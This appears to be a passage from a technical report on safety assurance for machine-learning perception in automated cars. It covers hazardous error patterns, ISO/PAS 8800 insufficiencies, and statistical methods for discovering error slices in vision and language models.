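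Their alternative works back from the brakes to the camera. In their example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it stops after 15 seconds and 15² / (2 × 1) = 112.5 metres, 5 metres short of the vehicle. In an emergency it can brake at 8 m/s².

They then interrupt the braking in a mathematical model of the approach. During an interruption the car speeds up by 1 m/s every second, up to its top speed of 15 m/s. Early in the approach it has enough room to recover. According to their equations, the worst moment comes when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about 8 metres from the vehicle. An interruption of 1.97 seconds at that point leaves it 1.3 metres away at 4.5 m/s, and full braking then stops it just as the bumpers touch. No shorter interruption can cause contact at any point in the approach.

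Several short interruptions are never worse than a single one of the same total length at the worst moment, so it is enough to limit the total length. In one simulated approach, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a crash at 6 m/s, as did a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at a critical moment. The next table gives the worst outcome for each range. The severity classes come from the functional safety standard ISO 26262 and run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

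| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

To convert time without braking into detector errors, the model divides the 15 seconds into 150 steps of a tenth of a second, with one camera frame per step. The 1.97 seconds without braking rounds down to 19 steps. Between the detector and the brakes, a program called a tracker keeps an object on record for a few frames after the detector loses it. The tracker can make up for some of the detector's misses but never adds any, so a collision requires at least 19 missed detections in the 150 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima call a pattern such as "19 or more misses in 150 frames" a hazardous error pattern. The number 19 applies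 only to this simplified car, which measures speed and distance perfectly and reacts without delay.

This kind of reasoning works for brakes and trackers because engineers can read their logic. It stops at the detector, which is a network, so the remaining step is statistical. The engineers divide the conditions in which the detector will operate into partitions, for instance by the type of vehicle ahead, its position, the layout of the road and the weather. In each partition *y* they use test recordings to estimate *P*(*E* | *y*), the probability that an approach contains the hazardous error pattern *E*. They multiply this by *λ*(*y*), the number of such approaches per kilometre of driving, and add up the results:

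*λ*(*E*) = Σ *P*(*E* | *y*) × *λ*(*y*).

As an invented example, suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle in clear weather 50 times per 1,000 km, and the pattern occurs in one of every 100,000 such approaches. In fog there is one approach per 1,000 km, and the pattern occurs in one of every 1,000. Clear weather contributes 0.0005 hazardous sequences per 1,000 km and fog contributes 0.001, so the total is 0.0015, or one in about 670,000 km. The engineers compare this total with the risk they have decided to accept. They count every hazardous sequence as a crash, although many would end harmlessly, so the estimate is conservative.

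Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the first part of the method on a real automated driving program in a detailed simulator. With this program's settings and reaction times, their model predicted no collision if the detector missed the stationary vehicle in 16 frames or fewer. They then suppressed detections at the worst point of the approach, with 100 runs for each number of frames. No runs ended in a collision with 23 consecutive misses, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because the model assumes that a car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it is not braking. They proposed limiting the probability of 24 or more misses for this car, which normally stops within 56 frames. That limit is less cautious than the 16 misses their model supports, since 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. They did not apply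 the statistical part of the method to this detector, so the example contains no measured rates by partition.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima would still use lists of known triggering conditions to decide how to draw the partitions and which test data to collect. They name CV-HAZOP, the Vienna checklist for cameras, as a source. They also accept that knowing a cause can help engineers correct a weakness and can strengthen the argument that a car is safe.

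The method drops only one of the four premises, that the condition causes the failure. People still have to describe the partitions, but not the exact trigger. The failure rate in each partition has to be the same on the road as in the test data. If the partitions omit a type of situation, the sum omits its crashes. To account for incomplete partitions, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include an allowance for overlooked situations, which engineers would estimate from existing catalogues of scenarios. Later sections examine the evidence on how stable failure rates are and how much catalogues leave out.

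The method also depends on readable components between the network and the brakes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima acknowledge that their backward reasoning does not apply to systems that consist mainly of networks, because people cannot interpret the numbers that one network passes to the next. It therefore does not apply to most language-model agents. Testers could still partition an agent's tasks and estimate the rate of harmful outcomes in each partition, but they would have to count those outcomes directly. Harmful outcomes are usually rarer than the errors that lead up to them, so the estimates would need more data.

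### Where a failure rate falls short

In the invented figures, fog accounts for two thirds of the risk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list three responses to a rate that is too high: improve the detector, make the rest of the car more tolerant of its errors, or exclude the troublesome conditions from the ODD. Engineers can increase safety margins or ban driving in fog without knowing why the detector fails, but to improve the detector they need to know the cause, or at least have a good guess. The detector may have had too few foggy images in training, it may rely on sharp outlines that fog removes, or the problem may be the dim light that often accompanies fog. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and engineers can't tell from the rate which one is true.

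*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review failures of clinical AI by classifying each case by trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action. In one example, the trigger is a patient whose medicines interact. The mechanism is a "detection-action dissociation", in which recognising a problem does not lead to the right action, and the effect on care is an unsuitable recommendation. The corrective action is an automatic check for interactions and a review by a pharmacist. A hospital that knew only the rate of unsuitable recommendations would have no reason to choose that check over any other. The framework is still a proposal, and the example does not establish that classifying failures this way leads to better repairs.

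*Output Type Before Quality* (2026) used safety standards to derive 19 criteria for methods that explain an AI system's behaviour. The standards gave the strongest support for using causal information to identify hazards and investigate incidents. For monitoring a car on the road, a signal that something is abnormal could be enough. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026), a position paper on robots, distinguishes a general causal claim from a claim about one incident. The paper concerns a network's internal components, but the distinction also matters for catalogues. Evidence that fog raises the number of misses does not establish that fog caused the miss in a particular crash.

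A rate can also mislead when a partition mixes easy inputs with hard ones. Assume that 90% of the foggy approaches in the test data are in thin fog, where the hazardous pattern occurs once in 10,000 approaches, and 10% are in dense fog, where it occurs once in 100. The rate for the whole partition is then

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109,

or about one in 920. This is correct as long as the roads have the same mixture. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a region where 40% of foggy approaches are in dense fog, the rate rises to 0.00406, or about one in 250, although neither the car nor its behaviour in either kind of fog has changed. And a driver who crosses a valley with dense fog every morning faces the rate of one in 100 from the beginning.

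Splitting the partition solves the problem if someone knows that fog density matters, which is the kind of knowledge a catalogue of triggering conditions contains. Engineers cannot split everything as a precaution, because each partition needs its own data. To show with 95% confidence that the pattern occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 approaches in a partition, they need about 3,000 approaches from that partition without an occurrence.

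Czarnecki and Kuwajima are therefore right that engineers can assess the overall risk of a finished car without knowing what causes its failures, as long as the roads are like those in its test data. It is much harder to do without the causes when engineers want to improve the detector or take the car somewhere new. Czarnecki and Kuwajima themselves use trigger lists to draw the partitions, which suggests that the two approaches work best together.

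### Insufficiencies and where they occur

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that use AI, with a focus on machine learning. It applies more widely than ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on an awareness of the surroundings. For example, an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance comes under ISO/PAS 8800 only. ISO considered the field too varied and fast-moving for detailed requirements on every product, so the document gives principles that each developer uses to argue that its own system is safe.

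ISO/PAS 8800 also proposes a causal model for the insufficiencies of AI systems. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, by UL Solutions, a company that sells training and consulting on the specification, gives an example. The people who specify the training data leave out a type of animal, so the dataset contains no pictures of it and the trained model has a gap. The gap does no harm until such an animal steps onto the road. The animal's presence there is the triggering condition. The trained model fails to detect the animal or mistakes it for something else, and this error contributes to hazardous behaviour by the car, which may result in a collision.

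In the radar example, the chain began with a design decision about a sensor. Here it goes back to a decision about data, which engineers can correct by adding the animal to the dataset requirements, collecting pictures of it and retraining the model. *Output Type Before Quality* identifies clauses in ISO 21448 that call for tracing triggers and insufficiencies, and clauses in ISO/PAS 8800 that call for tracing dataset requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 also recommends deriving safety requirements from insufficiencies discovered during operation, so a catalogue entry could lead to a new data requirement.

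The missing animal is an easy example, though, because engineers can name it and easily check that it is absent from the data. They cannot write a data requirement for a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. Even for the animal, the explanation remains a hypothesis until the engineers retrain the model with the new pictures and find that it detects the animal.

Hawkins lists the "known insufficiencies of the AI system and the corresponding subdomains of the input space" among the documents that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. A subdomain is part of the range of possible inputs, much like one of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's partitions. If Hawkins's stop-sign detector meets its requirements in only part of that range, its developers have to report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then take precautions.

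The example begins with a limit on how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, though Hawkins gives no figure for it. The engineers derive three requirements from this limit and from assumptions about speed, braking and the camera. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres of the car. It must report no sign in more than 99% of the frames that contain none. It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers then replace all three requirements with a single score from 0 to 1, mean average precision, which combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well it outlines them. The score must be at least 0.90 across the listed settings of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage.

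Czarnecki and Kuwajima's point about persistent errors reveals a weakness in the first of these requirements. A detector that misses each sign in one frame in twenty, at random, is probably harmless. A detector that finds 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appear, but never finds the other one, also reaches 95% if each sign appears in the same number of frames, and it could send the car through a junction without stopping. Hawkins says that the system's designers can specify how many frames each sign must be detected in, but the 95% requirement does not include such a number. A limit on misses per sign would allow the first detector and rule out the second.

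The example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The engineers remove signs that do not exist in Britain, where the car will drive, and set aside a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing. They also need data for "each viable combination" of the six features. The 1,728 combinations and 43 classes give 74,304 cases, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, and the engineers merge several rare classes of wildlife sign, but even half as many cases would leave little more than one image per case. They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones.

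The engineers pay particular attention to fog, which is difficult for the car's type of sensor. They add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and find the level at which the detector no longer meets its requirement. The score stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. A catalogue entry based on this test would pair an insufficiency, a score below 0.90, with a subdomain, haze above 0.5. Hawkins mentions that such findings could lead the engineers to allow the car to drive only up to a certain level of fog.

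Such an entry would have a better foundation than most. It is easy to put into words, and because the engineers changed only the haze, they can be confident that the haze lowered the score. But 0.5 is a software setting that neither a driver nor a weather service can measure, so someone has to convert it into metres of visibility and check that real fog affects the detector in the same way. The stated aim of the test was also to show that the detector copes with fog as well as a competent human driver, and a score of 0.90 does not show that unless someone has tested drivers on similar images. Finally, the threshold applies to only one trained model, so, like the expert lists, it needs checking again after retraining.

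*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its AI components, and says that no such translation exists for cars that drive themselves while a person stands ready to take over. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's calculation, which works back from impact speeds to missed frames, is one way to supply this translation, at least for simple manoeuvres such as braking behind a stationary vehicle.

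There is less guidance for language models in cars. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examined how ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 apply to such models and found their solutions incomplete. The paper focused on delays in the model's response and on value alignment (whether a model behaves as people want it to). ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment.

ISO is now preparing a replacement for ISO/PAS 8800, which it marked for revision on 10 February 2026. According to ISO's project record, it abandoned an earlier plan for a new two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards instead. Part 1 of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* will define the terms and concepts, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, are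 left to later parts.

The same group of experts began two technical reports on 2 June 2026. The German standards institute, DIN, has a project page for each, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* for ISO TR 25016 and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* for ISO TR 25026. Technical reports are not binding, but TR 25026 could still be useful if it recommends measures of how long a detector's errors last, because the 95% requirement for stop signs does not include one.

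## Finding groups of inputs on which a model errs more often

Engineers who have a trained network can start from its errors instead of an expert's expectations. They run it on labelled data, note which inputs it gets wrong and look for groups in which errors are unusually common. If a detector errs on 5% of street images overall but on 20% of those with a wet road at night, engineers who check only the average will miss the problem. Researchers call such a group a slice, or error slice, and they call the search for these groups slice discovery.

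### What counts as a slice

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, give a compact definition. The method receives a trained model *f* and a dataset of inputs *x* with their correct answers *y*. A loss *ℓ* measures how wrong each output is. In the simplest case it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. The method returns rules that decide which examples belong to a group, and a group *S* qualifies if

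average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) within *S* > average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) overall + *ε*,

where *ε* is a margin that the user chooses. The members must also be as coherent as possible, meaning that a person could recognise what they have in common. The search needs held-out data, because a network often fits its training examples almost perfectly and leaves few errors to study.

This section uses wet roads as an invented example. A detector errs on 500 of 10,000 street images, an average error rate of 5%. Of the 10,000 images, 200 show a wet road at night, and the detector errs on 40 of them. The error rate in this group is 20%, which is 15 percentage points above the average. The group counts as a slice if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is 20 points, as Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) chose for their program *HiBug2*. There is no standard margin, so the number of slices found in a model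 depends partly on which margin is chosen.

The coherence requirement is harder to state precisely, but the definition would be useless without it. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* that anyone could satisfy the first requirement by putting all the misclassified examples in one group. The group would have an error rate of 100%, but engineers would learn nothing new from it.

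Finding a slice also does not establish a triggering condition, because the slice shows only a correlation in one dataset. The wet roads may not have caused the 40 errors, for example if most of those images came from a single car with a dirty camera lens. The errors may not be hazardous either, since the detector could be missing parked cars behind a barrier, or missing each object in only one frame.

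Some slices come closer to being triggering conditions than others. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that were supposed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors use to treat the condition. The models often erred on patients without a drain. Their reliance on the drain plausibly explains these errors, which could clearly cause harm because untreated patients most need the diagnosis. At the other extreme, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The largest slice it found consisted of 14,065 married people. The slice is valid, but a wrong income prediction injures nobody, and it is unclear from the slice whether marriage itself or something associated with it causes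 the errors.

### Searching combinations of tags

The census data suit slice discovery because they come with tags. Every person has an age, an occupation, a level of education and so on, and a slice is a combination such as "male, with a doctorate". Chung and colleagues' program, Slice Finder, begins with single tags. It compares the average loss of the people who have a tag with that of everyone else and calculates an effect size,

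*φ* = √2 × (*ψ*(*S*) − *ψ*(*S*′)) / √(*σ*²(*S*) + *σ*²(*S*′)),

where *S*′ is everyone outside the group, *ψ* is the average loss and *σ*² its variance. The effect size expresses the difference between the groups relative to the spread within them. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For the wet roads it is √2 × (0.200 − 0.047) / √(0.160 + 0.045), or about 0.48, which would pass the threshold of 0.4 that the researchers used in several experiments.

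A group that passes must also differ significantly from the rest in a statistical test. The program then adds a second tag, then a third, only to groups that have not qualified, until it has found as many slices as the user asked for. Leaving qualifying groups undivided keeps the results short and easy to read, but Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that it may hide the slices with the largest errors. This matters for safety because a triggering condition is usually a combination. If "night" qualifies by itself, Slice Finder reports it and never examines "night, wet road", where the error rate could be several times higher.

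SliceLine gives every sufficiently large combination a score instead:

score = *α*(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − *α*)(*n*/|*S*| − 1).

Here *e*ₛ is the error rate in the slice, *e* the overall error rate, *n* the number of examples and |*S*| the number in the slice. The first term raises the score for a high error rate, the second lowers it for a small slice, and *α* sets the balance. For the wet roads, *e*ₛ/*e* is 4 and *n*/|*S*| is 50. With *α* = 0.95, the usual setting in the experiments, the score is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.40, and any slice that scores above zero counts as a problem. With *α* = 0.9 the score is −2.2, and the slice disappears from the results. With *α* = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, no slice can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole dataset, so a user who keeps the default could conclude that the model has no weak spots.

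The program finds the highest-scoring combinations of tags without examining every combination. Adding a tag to a group can only remove examples, so neither the group's size nor its number of errors can grow. The program uses these limits to calculate the best score that any narrower group could reach, and it skips the narrower groups if that score is too low. Groups must also contain at least 1% of the data. In a dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of about 76 million possible tags were common enough. A cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six tags in less than 45 minutes.

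### The best of thousands

Results from a search on this scale are harder to trust than a test of one condition chosen in advance. Suppose an engineer took "wet road at night" from an expert list before looking at any results. If the condition made no difference, the 200 images would contain about 10 errors, give or take 3. The probability of finding 40 or more by chance is less than one in ten trillion, so the engineer can conclude that the detector does worse on such images and estimate its true error rate on them at between 15% and 26%.

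If a program had tried 4,000 groups of 200 images and returned this one as the worst, luck still could not explain all 40 errors. Even with 4,000 attempts, the chance of luck alone producing such a group is below one in a billion. But 20% would no longer be a fair estimate of the group's error rate, because the worst group in a search is likely to be one that is difficult and on which the model also happened to do badly in this sample. A group with a true error rate of 12% produces 40 or more errors in 200 images about once in 1,200 samples. If the search included 1,200 such groups, one of them would probably look this bad, and its error rate on new images would fall back to around 12%.

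When error counts are small, a group's high error rate may be no evidence of a weakness if the engineer found the group by searching through many. Suppose a group of 200 images has 20 errors, twice the average. If the engineer chose the group beforehand, this is good evidence of a weakness, because only about 1 in 400 random groups of that size would have so many errors. But a search through 4,000 random groups would find about ten like it, even if the detector's errors had no pattern.

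Testing many slices raises the chance of a false alarm, which statisticians call the multiple-comparisons problem. Chung and colleagues give the example of eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. To limit false alarms, Slice Finder uses a procedure called alpha-investing. It starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some on each test, and regains some whenever a test finds a slice. The procedure keeps E(*V*)/E(*R*) at or below a limit that the user sets, where *V* is the number of false discoveries, *R* is the number of all discoveries, and E denotes the expected value. The number of tests doesn't have to be known in advance.

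Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine because slices must be fairly large, the list is short, and people inspect it with the help of statistical tests. The minimum size does help, but groups with high error by chance still tend to end up on a short list of the worst groups, and looking at a group's members won't reveal that it got there by chance. Any statistical test at that stage also has to account for all the groups the program tried first.

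A simple safeguard is to search for groups in one half of the data and count errors in the other half, since the search cannot have picked up chance patterns in images it never used. Another is to name the group before looking at the errors, as in the expert's case. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for this purpose. The user describes a group in words, and a language model marks its members in the dataset. This makes it easy to test an entry from a list such as CV-HAZOP, but the test is valid only if the user did not get the idea from the same errors that now serve as evidence.

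### When a model writes the tags

Photographs rarely come with tags for conditions such as wet roads or dirty lenses, so HiBug2 uses GPT, OpenAI's family of models, to generate them. It prompts GPT to describe how pairs of images differ, then to list features that could make the task difficult. GPT's answers cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including clutter and sharpness. GPT then tags every image, and HiBug2 searches combinations of tags for groups on which the model being tested errs more often. Most of the experiments used combinations of three tags and ignored groups with fewer than ten images.

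Chen and colleagues applied it to models that distinguish five kinds of bear, including teddy bears. One of the models, BLIP, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo's iron fence. A fence does not blur an image or hide much of the bear, so an expert listing conditions that cause problems for cameras would have had little reason to include it.

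The program found 384 error slices for BLIP, 499 for another public model, CLIP, and 1,086 for a smaller network, ResNet18. Across four object detectors, the number ranged from 2,014 to 4,808. There were only about 4,250 bear images, so the slices must overlap heavily, and some of the smaller ones are probably due to chance, so the number of slices is not the number of defects. ResNet18 was right 78% of the time on a separate test set. At that accuracy, a group of ten images qualifies as an error slice if the network gets at least five wrong, which happens in about one random group in 21. To limit such accidents, HiBug2 requires at least ten images per slice, but it does not correct for the number of groups it tries.

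The worst tenth of slices for each of the four detectors overlapped by 86% on average, compared with only 31% for the three bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues suggest that detectors fail on inherently difficult scenes, while a classifier's failures depend more on its training data.

Automatic tags are sometimes wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues show that these mistakes can have a large effect on a group's average, although Chen and colleagues expect a few mistakes to have little effect. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP to tag each pedestrian along the dimensions of an operational design domain, such as clothing or how much of the person is hidden, and then search the tags with a modified SliceLine. CLIP tagged portraits well in an earlier study, but it did worse with pedestrians in street scenes, who are often distant, badly lit or partly hidden.

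Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 5% of the others, and only 60% of the people tagged "dark clothing" really wear it. The error rate among the tagged people is then

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%.

Almost half of the excess has disappeared, and with a margin of 10 points the slice might go unnoticed. If someone has checked a sample of the tags by hand, it is possible to recover the true rate. Let *p* be the share of tagged people who really belong to the slice, and *q* the share of untagged people who really do not. Then

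true rate = (*q* × rate among tagged − (1 − *p*) × rate among untagged) / (*p* + *q* − 1).

If *q* is 95%, the error rate among untagged people is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, and the formula gives (0.95 × 14% − 0.4 × 5.75%) / 0.55 = 20%, which is the correct rate.

This simple version assumes that the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found is not always true. For example, a pedestrian in deep shadow may be hard for both, in which case the detector most often misses the people who are tagged wrongly. The full formula has extra terms for this, but estimating them takes a lot of human labelling, so the practical method leaves them out.

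### Domino, step by step

Tags can reveal only error patterns that involve attributes a person or model has tagged. Other methods search embeddings for regions where errors are concentrated. Domino is the best-known example. Eyuboglu and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that learned to detect birds from photographs in which birds and sky usually appear together, so it often detects a bird in pictures of an empty sky.

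Domino first embeds the images with a model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions to represent images and text in the same space. A picture of an empty sky lies close to other pictures of the sky and to the word "sky".

The second step is to sort the images into groups with a mixture model, a statistical description of data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Ordinary clustering would consider only the embeddings. Domino assumes that each group also has its own typical mix of correct labels and its own typical mix of predictions. For image *i*, let *zᵢ* be the embedding, *yᵢ* the correct label and *ŷᵢ* the classifier's prediction. The program adjusts the groups to maximise

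Σᵢ log Σⱼ *P*(*Sⱼ*) × *P*(*zᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) × [*P*(*yᵢ* | *Sⱼ*) × *P*(*ŷᵢ* | *Sⱼ*)]^*γ*.

*P*(*Sⱼ*) is the share of images in group *j*. The next factor is high when the image resembles the others in the group, and the part in square brackets is high when the image has the group's usual label and prediction. One group might contain pictures of the sky with the label "no bird" and the prediction "bird". The number *γ* controls how much labels and predictions affect the grouping. If *γ* is zero, errors have no effect. If it is very large, the method sorts images by type of error, and what they show has little effect.

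The third step is to describe each group in words. The program averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. For the empty skies, this removes whatever is typical of pictures without birds and leaves what is distinctive about this group. The program then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest, which should be something like "sky". A later section discusses whether people draw the right conclusions from such descriptions.

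To test how often Domino works, the researchers built 1,235 cases in which a model had a deliberately planted weakness, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Either a type of input was rare in training, the class was correlated with something irrelevant (like birds with sky), or many labels in one subgroup were wrong. Domino identified 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For the photographs, it ranked the group's exact name or a synonym first in 35% of cases with rare groups, 41% with correlations and 39% with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten in roughly half the cases.

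Domino missed almost two thirds of the weaknesses that researchers already knew about and had built the tests around. On the correlated slices in photographs, it did worse than a crude baseline that grouped images by correct label and prediction and ignored their content. For example, the baseline put all the false reports of a bird in one group, which matched the planted slice well because most of those pictures probably showed sky. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give people "a false sense of security" about the failures it misses.

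When the researchers replaced CLIP with the internal representation of the classifier under test, the average score for trained photograph classifiers fell by nearly 15 points. The drop was much smaller for correlated slices, probably because a classifier that relies on the sky has to represent it. CLIP's embeddings reflect what people write in captions, which helps to explain why its groups are easier to name. But a failure that depends on a kind of image noise that captions don't mention would probably be scattered across many groups.

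Domino's groups need another check before anyone quotes an error rate for them, because Domino uses the classifier's predictions to form the groups. A group of empty skies that the classifier labelled "bird", for example, consists almost entirely of errors. To learn how often the classifier fails on empty skies, someone has to gather all the pictures of empty skies, including those it classified correctly.

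### Newer methods and their scores

Yu and colleagues use optimisation to find these groups. Their method links each image to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then selects a set of limited size whose members have high losses and many links to one another. They tested it on the benchmark from the Domino work, measuring precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belonged to the planted slice. Their method scored 61% for rare slices, 61% for wrong labels and 47% for correlations, compared with 53%, 52% and 36% for Domino.

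*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) goes further by changing the model under test. It uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict features such as "medium size" or "lake" and then choose a class from these features alone. When such a model errs, an engineer can overwrite a predicted feature and see whether the answer changes. CB-SLICE uses these changes to find the features that most affect the model's answers on misclassified images, and then groups the images by the model's predictions of those features.

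The table gives precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages. K-means is a standard clustering algorithm, and Spotlight and GEORGE are earlier slice discovery methods that use the tested network's embeddings.

| Dataset | K-means | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
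| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE came first on three datasets and tied with GEORGE on the fourth. Its advantage is larger when all members of a group are counted instead of only the ten most typical. On Waterbirds, 70% of the members of its groups belonged to the matching planted slice, compared with 17% for Domino. Domino scored 0.72 on the ten most typical members, but most of the other images in its groups were unrelated, so an engineer who looked only at the first ten would get much too favourable an impression.

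The Waterbirds results also show that a slice can differ from a trigger. The dataset contains land birds and water birds, mostly in front of matching backgrounds, and the planted slices are the images where bird and background don't match. But the model classified about 80% of the land birds on water correctly. In one group of misclassified land birds, it had wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that nearly always goes with water birds in this dataset. The bird's apparent size and the lake behind it seem to have caused these errors together, so "land bird on water" describes a much wider set of images than the ones the model misclassifies.

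The method works only with concept bottleneck models, and someone has to supply the concepts, which for Waterbirds meant 112 annotations of bird parts as well as the backgrounds. It also groups only misclassified images, so it produces what this report calls failure clusters, the subject of the next section. To find out whether the model errs more often on images that fit a group's description, someone must also count the correctly classified images that fit it.

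Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Konforti and colleagues report that Domino has a precision at 10 of 0.53 for an ordinary network on Waterbirds, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, report 1.00 on the same dataset. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the usual validation images with a sample from the training set, in which mismatched backgrounds are rare. That is closer to the situation of an engineer who does not know what to look for.

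### Relations between objects

GH-ESD is for object detection, where a detector may miss one object in an image but find all the others. It starts with hypotheses written as phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Some of these phrases come from a language model's general knowledge and others from descriptions of the images. A second model then scores how well each phrase fits each object, from 0 to 1.

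Zhang and colleagues then test whether errors become more common as inputs match a phrase more closely, instead of making the usual comparison of two error rates. If hidden bicycles are a problem, the detector should miss clearly hidden bicycles more often than doubtful cases. The phrase "very distant cars" failed this test because the errors followed no consistent trend.

To evaluate GH-ESD, three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours on these and a similar set for segmentation. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched a defined failure, and that together they covered 90% of the failures. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% matched, and they covered 71%. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't identify what is in front of the bicycle,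 and no combination of simple tags expresses that a dumpster resembles a truck.

Two details of the evaluation probably make the results look better than they should. Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the defined failures, so the test data contain few of the scattered errors that produce false alarms in practice. Their main test for a trend also takes the steepest slope among many small windows of data, which can be steep by chance. Reassuringly for the general approach, a standard rank correlation test they tried as a check performed about equally well and remained stable when they corrected for multiple comparisons.

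### Slices in language models

An engineer working with a language model may have only a single error to start from. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London. The model may treat cold cities as northern ones. GPT-5 also wrongly said that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, which supported that guess.

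In active slice discovery, a program selects an example and a person says whether it belongs to the same slice, a group of inputs on which the model errs more often. The program uses the answer to update its estimate of which inputs belong to the slice, then selects the next example. The researchers tested this on online comments that people had already sorted into groups, using the internal representations of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The best strategies selected the comments for which the program's predictions were least certain.

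The program judged whether comments belonged to a group called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy after 250 human answers, or 2% of the 12,504 available. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions, probably because their comments share more vocabulary. The 85.8% accuracy is less impressive if the group is small. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate. The experiment measured how well the program recognises a group that people had already defined, and did not establish that a model errs more often on that group.

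The method could still be useful for agents, whose failures people often have to judge one by one. But each of these examples was a short text with one label. In a long conversation, people would first have to agree on what the pattern is, and the refund granted after forty messages suggests that this could be difficult.

### One repair, several slices

Engineers can use slices to decide which data to collect. Chen and colleagues gave ResNet18 about 500 additional training images from its worst slices, and its accuracy on bears rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. The same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the improvement came from having more data. Slices made a bigger difference for an object detector, raising its score from 0.651 to 0.683, while random images raised it to 0.655. In the GH-ESD experiments, ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised a detector's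 score for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and giving extra weight to partly hidden bicycles raised it to 33.6.

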